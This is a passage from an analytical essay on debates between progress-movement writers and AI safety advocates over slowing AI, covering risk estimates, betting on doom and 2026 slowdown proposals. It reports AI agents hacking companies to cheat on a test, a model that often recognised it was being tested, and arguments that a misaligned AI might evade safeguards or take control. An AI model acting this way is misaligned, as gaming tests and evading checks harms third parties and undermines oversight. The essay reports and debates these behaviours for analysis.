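Crawford became more specific in his 2024 exchange with Collier, which Asterisk published with the hope that Andreessen wouldn't read it "and polarize everyone again". He supported four kinds of measure:

- thorough testing of AI models before release
- monitoring of models once people are using them
- plans such as "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable
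- better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them

He opposed creating new government agencies to regulate AI, especially any with the power to approve systems before release, and most of all any that would require proof of safety. He also opposed licences for AI chips, computing clusters or training runs, and the worldwide tracking needed to enforce them.

Collier and Crawford disagreed more about where effective altruism was heading than about these measures. Both favour differential technological development, but Crawford complained that he saw far more praise for the idea than detailed work on what to build in particular fields. Without that work, he said, the idea "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress", which he thought was already happening with AI. He warned that effective altruists could become "neo-Luddites" in practice,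 even if they loved technology.

Collier answered that steering technology is as much about deciding what to build as about holding things back. She pointed to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on biotechnology safety. Very little of his work concerns regulation. His projects include security for machines that make DNA, wastewater monitoring for viruses, and germicidal ultraviolet light. She saw AI safety researchers around her in Berkeley doing similar things, such as designing better tests and finding ways to get useful work out of AIs that might be dangerous.

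The far-ultraviolet lamps that both camps want are another example. When Collier and some effective altruist friends discussed who might pay for a study of the lamps, she suggested the progress movement, because common illnesses reduce productivity. About two days later, Crawford made the same argument on Twitter. His institute is still interested, and the mentors for its 2026 summer programme for high-school students include an engineer who works on cleaning indoor air.

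Collier was less suspicious of regulation than Crawford and thought that competent agencies could be good for an industry, as in aviation. But she took his warning seriously. She called the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake that grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons, and she could easily imagine AI safety advocates making a similar one. She said that people who raise an alarm cannot easily control how strongly others respond.

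Crawford has not softened on regulation since. In a February digest, he reprinted Dean Ball's complaint about a proposed New York law that would make estate agents who use AI carry out yearly impact assessments (Crawford, 2026). Ball argued that such rules burden ordinary users more than AI developers and discourage people from experimenting.

### When the capability arrives before the safeguard

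In the manifesto, Crawford denies that there is any trade-off between safety and progress. He later accepts a trade-off between safety and speed, since drugs would reach patients sooner if nobody tested them. The two statements are consistent because he defines progress to include safety. But this definition settles very little about AI, because longtermists who want a slowdown are asking for less speed in return for more safety, which could be progress as Crawford defines it.

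Suppose a dangerous capability will be ready in two years and a reliable way to control it in five. To finish the safeguard in time without delaying the capability, researchers would have to work two and a half times as fast. If they only doubled their pace, they would be six months late. On the 700-year horizon from the previous section, waiting those six months would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If only people now alive count, the threshold would be about 0.35 points. Someone who agrees that safety is part of progress still has to estimate the danger and decide whether to wait.

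In his 2022 essay, Crawford accepts a ban on research if it is either narrow or temporary. His model is the pause before the 1975 Asilomar conference, when genetic engineers stopped certain experiments for about eight months while they worked out safety procedures. One reader objected that a threat of extinction might call for a ban that was neither narrow nor temporary. Even a temporary ban can last a long time if it ends only when a safeguard works and nobody knows how to build one.

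Someone also has to decide when to stop waiting. Crawford ends his chapter by telling scientists and engineers that "it is up to you to judge when it is ready." They understand the technology best. But the people who decided at Asilomar were mostly academic scientists, while AI companies have investors and competitors.

Government also plays a larger part in Crawford's own examples than this message suggests. In 1937 a poisonous drug formula killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. FDA scientists, whose names Crawford wants people to remember, then spent two decades working out how to do the tests properly. Carmakers, too, began the intensive research that produced the catalytic converter after clean-air laws required drastic cuts in emissions. Crawford answers that laws mostly fix problems after they appear,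 and that preventing them depends on researchers. But the drug law now keeps untested medicines off the market, which is very close to the power he would deny an AI agency. He could fairly reply that the FDA also blocks useful drugs. Calling safety part of progress doesn't settle whether an AI agency would do more good than harm, which depends on how large the risk is and how well the agency could measure it.

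The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) asks the more useful question of how civilisation can supply enough safety as science gives people more power to improve and to damage the world. UL's history shows that a market can supply a lot of safety when insurers have to pay for each failure. But insurers have no such reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

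In *No silver bullet*, his newest argument, Crawford criticises AI safety advocates who dismiss any proposal that would not work against the most powerful AI imaginable. He grants that they have a good reason, since half-measures can create false confidence and some disasters may be too severe to learn from. But he thinks people should welcome every measure that adds some security, and he expects AI to become safe gradually, as cities did.

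How well layers of safeguards work depends on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous events, and do so independently, only one event in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2 percent of events can defeat all three at once, the overall failure rate is about 20 times as high. Unlike a fire, a capable AI with bad goals might look for a way around its safeguards, as a human attacker would, so its dangers may resemble the second case more than the first.

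Another of Crawford's essays from January 2026, How to tame a complex system, argues that people can control things they cannot predict, as long as they know how much those things vary. Engineers don't know when the next flood will come, but they know roughly how high a once-in-a-century flood will be and can build a levee higher than that. For AI, that would mean knowing how capable the next models will be and how badly they might behave.

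The February 2026 digest includes evidence that this is difficult. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested, which a household appliance cannot do. Crawford also reprinted a warning from Chris Painter of METR that capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, and that measurement might come too late. METR measures what AI models can do, and Crawford had compared it to Underwriters Laboratories in the Asterisk exchange.

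In the same digest, Crawford discussed research from Anthropic suggesting that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. He agreed that people had paid too little attention to accidents, but doubted that the finding would hold as AI improved, because a more coherent AI is better at pursuing a wrong goal. He wrote that misaligned AI, the older fear, was no less worrying than before.

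## Is the danger from AI known well enough to justify slowing it down?

Deciding whether the risk from AI justifies a delay requires at least a rough idea of how large that risk is. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Tyler Cowen argued that nobody knows even roughly how large it is and that America should go ahead with AI anyway.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen's argument in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

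1. Americans have lived for decades in an unusual calm, with their country dominant and no truly radical new technology. That calm is ending whatever anyone decides, so staying put is not an option.
2. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a major technology, or even the medium-run ones. When printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would lead to.
3. Every specific future is therefore unlikely, including one in which AI wipes out humanity.
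4. AI promises immense benefits, including help with other existential risks. If America waits, China may take the lead, and international cooperation is not a realistic alternative.
5. So "we should take the plunge."

Cowen also argues that intelligent people grow more pessimistic the longer they discuss an unknown future, because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated new world would work. He recommends "radical agnosticism" instead. He still supports work on AI alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

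He expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and should at least get some benefit in return.

### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. Alexander thought humanity would probably survive, and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent. But he said Cowen's reasoning would be bad even if AI never did any harm.

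Alexander tried two ways of strengthening the argument. The first starts from the fact that new inventions have never killed everyone, but he could equally start from the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species appeared and, by his account, wiped out its predecessor. The second treats extinction as one of a hundred possibilities and so gives it a 1 percent chance. In response, he imagined a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries or travellers short of uranium, but thinking of more harmless explanations would not make the ship less dangerous.

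Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and humanity dies out in 33 of them, each time by a different route. Each of those futures has only a 1 percent chance, yet the risk of extinction is 33 percent. Cowen can be right that each specific future is remote, but it is a mistake to infer from this that extinction is remote.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a similar weakness. He says someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. Extinction then gets 50 percent if the only outcomes are extinction and survival, but a third if "humans survive without any power" counts as a separate outcome. His 33 percent estimate therefore has to come from arguments about AI itself, which his reply to Cowen mostly leaves out.

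The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supplied some of those arguments in an almost line-by-line response to Cowen's essay. He agreed that printing, fire and nearly every other invention had been good, and he had no hope of preventing the next generation of AI models. But he argued that earlier inventions were tools that people used for their own ends, whereas a system that was more intelligent than people, worked faster and could copy itself might pursue goals of its own, and taking control would help it achieve almost any goal. He did not regard an AI takeover as one specific scenario, because many chains of events could lead to it. He also argued that Cowen's example of fire supported his own view, since an observer of the first people to master it could not have foreseen the details of history but might well have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals.

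Mowshowitz also answered the point about China. He supposed, for illustration, that AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if America built it first and a 75 percent chance if China did. He argued that building it first might then be America's least bad choice, but that Americans should admit they were taking a 50 percent risk.

Despite these replies, Cowen is right that nobody can foresee a technology's long-run effects in detail, and he seems right that the calm he describes is ending. But neither premise makes extinction unlikely. Nor does either show that AI should advance as fast as possible, since people who cannot stop a technology may still be able to delay it.

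Cowen's remaining argument, about benefits and China, may be correct, but it depends on forecasts. He predicts in the same essay that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and elsewhere he expects humanity to last for centuries rather than tens of thousands of years. If nobody can see that far ahead, his own forecasts are unreliable too. Advocates of a slowdown have the same problem, because they have to predict that waiting would make AI safer rather than give the lead to someone more reckless.

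### Can anyone put a number on it?

Jason Crawford gave a milder version of Cowen's view in his 2024 Asterisk exchange with Collier. He said effective altruists see it as almost a duty to put a probability on any claim. People in the progress movement are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty, uncertainty too deep to sensibly describe with a probability. They often refuse to give a "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe.

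Crawford had a good example from Clara Collier of how such forecasts go wrong. When Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development, he thought people might need to build advanced AI sooner to protect themselves from self-replicating nanotechnology. Two decades later, longtermists worry far more about AI than about nanotechnology.

Collier conceded that p(doom) lumps together very different outcomes, such as human extinction and a future in which AIs keep people on Earth as if in a nature reserve. She also conceded that it can give a false sense of rigour and that her own community was probably getting the number wrong. But she did not accept that the risk was unknowable. Most arguments about AI danger, she said, are about how existing technologies might perform over the next few years or decades. She argued that anyone who claims Knightian uncertainty about AI has to believe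 that no one can tell whether a technological upheaval is near or centuries of business as usual lie ahead. She found it more plausible to say that the evidence against doom was overwhelming, which is a factual claim that people can debate.

Collier's claims about what AI will be able to do are the best supported, because researchers can test each new model and follow the trend. They have much less evidence about whether people could control a system far more capable than any they have tested, and experts' estimates of the danger vary as a result. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The average was between 15 and 20 percent, because some respondents gave much higher figures.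 These are informed opinions, but there are no past cases to check them against.

### Why don't the worriers bet on disaster?

Cowen has also challenged people who fear AI to back their beliefs with money. He says those who expect a catastrophe should hold investments that pay off when markets fall. He once listed ten excuses he kept hearing, including "I don't know when the world is going to end", and rejected all of them.

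He returned to the subject in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, which answers the writer Tom Chivers. Chivers thought betting against the market would be a terrible idea because AI would most likely boost the economy enormously. He also saw some risk that AI would kill everyone, but then the bet would be pointless.

The price of a bet on human extinction can't show how likely people think extinction is. Suppose a contract costs $1 and pays $100 if AI kills everyone within a year. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent would calculate an expected payout of $20. But the contract pays only if the buyer, the seller and everyone who might have inherited the money are dead, so it is worth nothing to the buyer whether the risk is 20 percent or 90 percent.

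Cowen replies that most bad scenarios would include lesser catastrophes along the way, while people could still trade. He suggests put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Someone worried about AI could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts as insurance and keep everything else in shares. Cowen isn't impressed by worried people who own AI shares, because they can earn a normal return even if they are wrong about AI. He suspects that they don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect things to go so badly.

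Cowen's test is a fair challenge to anyone who expects a series of visible disasters before the final one, but it only measures how much people fear a crash that they would live to profit from. Suppose $10,000 of put options would pay $500,000 in a crash. Buying them breaks even if the chance of a crash that year is 2 percent, so someone who thinks it is 5 percent should buy. Someone else might see a 20 percent chance of extinction that year but expect a crash beforehand in only one case out of 20. That person has a 1 percent chance of being paid and should keep the money, despite being far more frightened.

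In his September reply, Yglesias explained why safety advocates' investment advice is mostly bullish. They believe AI will transform the world and that this could lead to human extinction. Their policy views are based on the danger, but the transformation matters more for their investments. The advice he has heard includes buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, taking a job at Anthropic for the stock, and buying options that pay if the whole market soars. For an investor, the opposite of a safety advocate is someone who thinks AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for safety advocates that their position is so hard to distinguish from optimism. But he also blames optimists for calling everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wondering why they don't act as if they were doomed.

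Some longtermists have publicly bet that AI will bring explosive economic growth. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, describes a wager in which Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, bet against the economist Ben Moll. The pot had reached $425,000. MacAskill's side forecasts growth of 15 percent a year, which would double an economy in about five years.

Bets like these show that some people who worry about AI sincerely expect it to be powerful, but they are not evidence that it is dangerous. A refusal to buy puts would not be evidence that AI is safe either, since someone can be half-hearted about a true belief.

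### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027. According to Axios' *First look*, the new plan calls for a deal between the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly, sharing everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, said a delay would give society more time to prepare. Verifying the deal would probably require some of the international tracking of AI computing that Crawford has opposed.

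If the plan delayed superintelligence by ten years, then by the earlier arithmetic it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.4 percentage points to justify the delay on Cowen's 700-year horizon, or by about 7 points if only people now alive count. The table shows what share of the total risk each reduction would be.

| Risk of extinction from AI without the delay | Share to remove, 700-year horizon | Share to remove, counting only people alive now |
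|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 4 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 percent | 14 percent | 70 percent |
| 5 percent | 29 percent | more than all of it |
| 1 percent | more than all of it | more than all of it |

A rough p(doom) is enough to use these figures. On the 700-year horizon, anyone who puts the risk above 5 percent should accept the delay if it would remove a third of the danger. But whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the risk is nearer 1 percent or 10, and people who refuse to give any probability cannot say which it is. The estimate matters less to longtermists who expect a much longer future. If humanity could last 10,000 years, the delay would be worthwhile even at a 1 percent risk, as long as it removed more than a tenth of that risk.

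According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, employees of the leading AI companies urged the US government in a statement of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A day later, Fortune (2026) put their number at more than 1,200. They want the ability to slow development if that becomes necessary, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but as The Decoder pointed out, they did not call for a pause.

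That summer a swarm of AI agents tried to cheat on a test by hacking several companies. Smith calls this the Hugging Face attack, after a platform for sharing AI models. It shows that AI agents will already attack outside systems to do well on a test, but not that they sought power or would have resisted being shut down, and it doesn't establish how likely extinction is.

Amodei went further in September. In his essay We Must Pace the Frontier, which Smith quotes, he wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," citing the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. In 2023 Cowen had seen no realistic prospect of international cooperation on AI. Now the heads of rival American companies wanted to coordinate, but China might still not join them.

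### How progress writers have responded

Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can do much to slow AI. In August, he wrote in The Free Press that when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow it, he answered "Not much". He thought AI companies might go bankrupt but the technology would keep advancing, as the internet did after the dot-com crash. He was not especially worried that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, had lost $35 billion in two weeks of July. He acknowledged that economic and political circumstances would affect the exact speed of progress, which supporters of a slowdown hope to influence.

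Tyler Cowen argued on 22 October that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because later rules may become excessive, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). He did not tie this argument to a specific policy proposal.

**Alex Tabarrok**, Cowen's co-author at Marginal Revolution, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at length in a September post, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), but doesn't add a view of his own on a slowdown. Aaronson says that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself was wrong. He writes that people once had to trust arguments and extrapolations about AI, but now they need only believe the front-page news. He still sees "enormous uncertainty" about what comes next.

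**Noah Smith**, an economics blogger, wrote in September that the safety discussion was missing two things: sceptics and China both needed to be "properly scared". In his roundup a few days later, Smith identified five groups that opposed a slowdown:

- the Trump administration, which feared for economic growth
- investors, who feared for their returns
- libertarians and techno-optimists, who objected on principle to regulating technological progress
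- China hawks, who feared losing the lead
- progressives who had insisted that AI did not work

He thought this alliance was losing the argument with the public, since majorities in both parties told pollsters that AI was moving too fast.

James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, doubted in August that a slowdown would happen. He cited AI's potential benefits, political polarisation and competition with China, among other reasons, and did not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down without government involvement. He also passed on a warning that when AI companies blame "competitive pressure" for their speed, ordinary people will take it to mean that the companies don't want to stop making money.

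By November, Smith had come to doubt that the right question is whether to slow AI to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) also summarises the evidence on whether one is coming. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of AI research, and that each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more.

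The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. METR's study of Anthropic also points towards faster progress, and METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration there. All of them argue from the performance of existing systems, as Collier said people could. But METR relied partly on Anthropic data that the public cannot see, and Smith says deciding how much of its report to believe takes a lot of guesswork.
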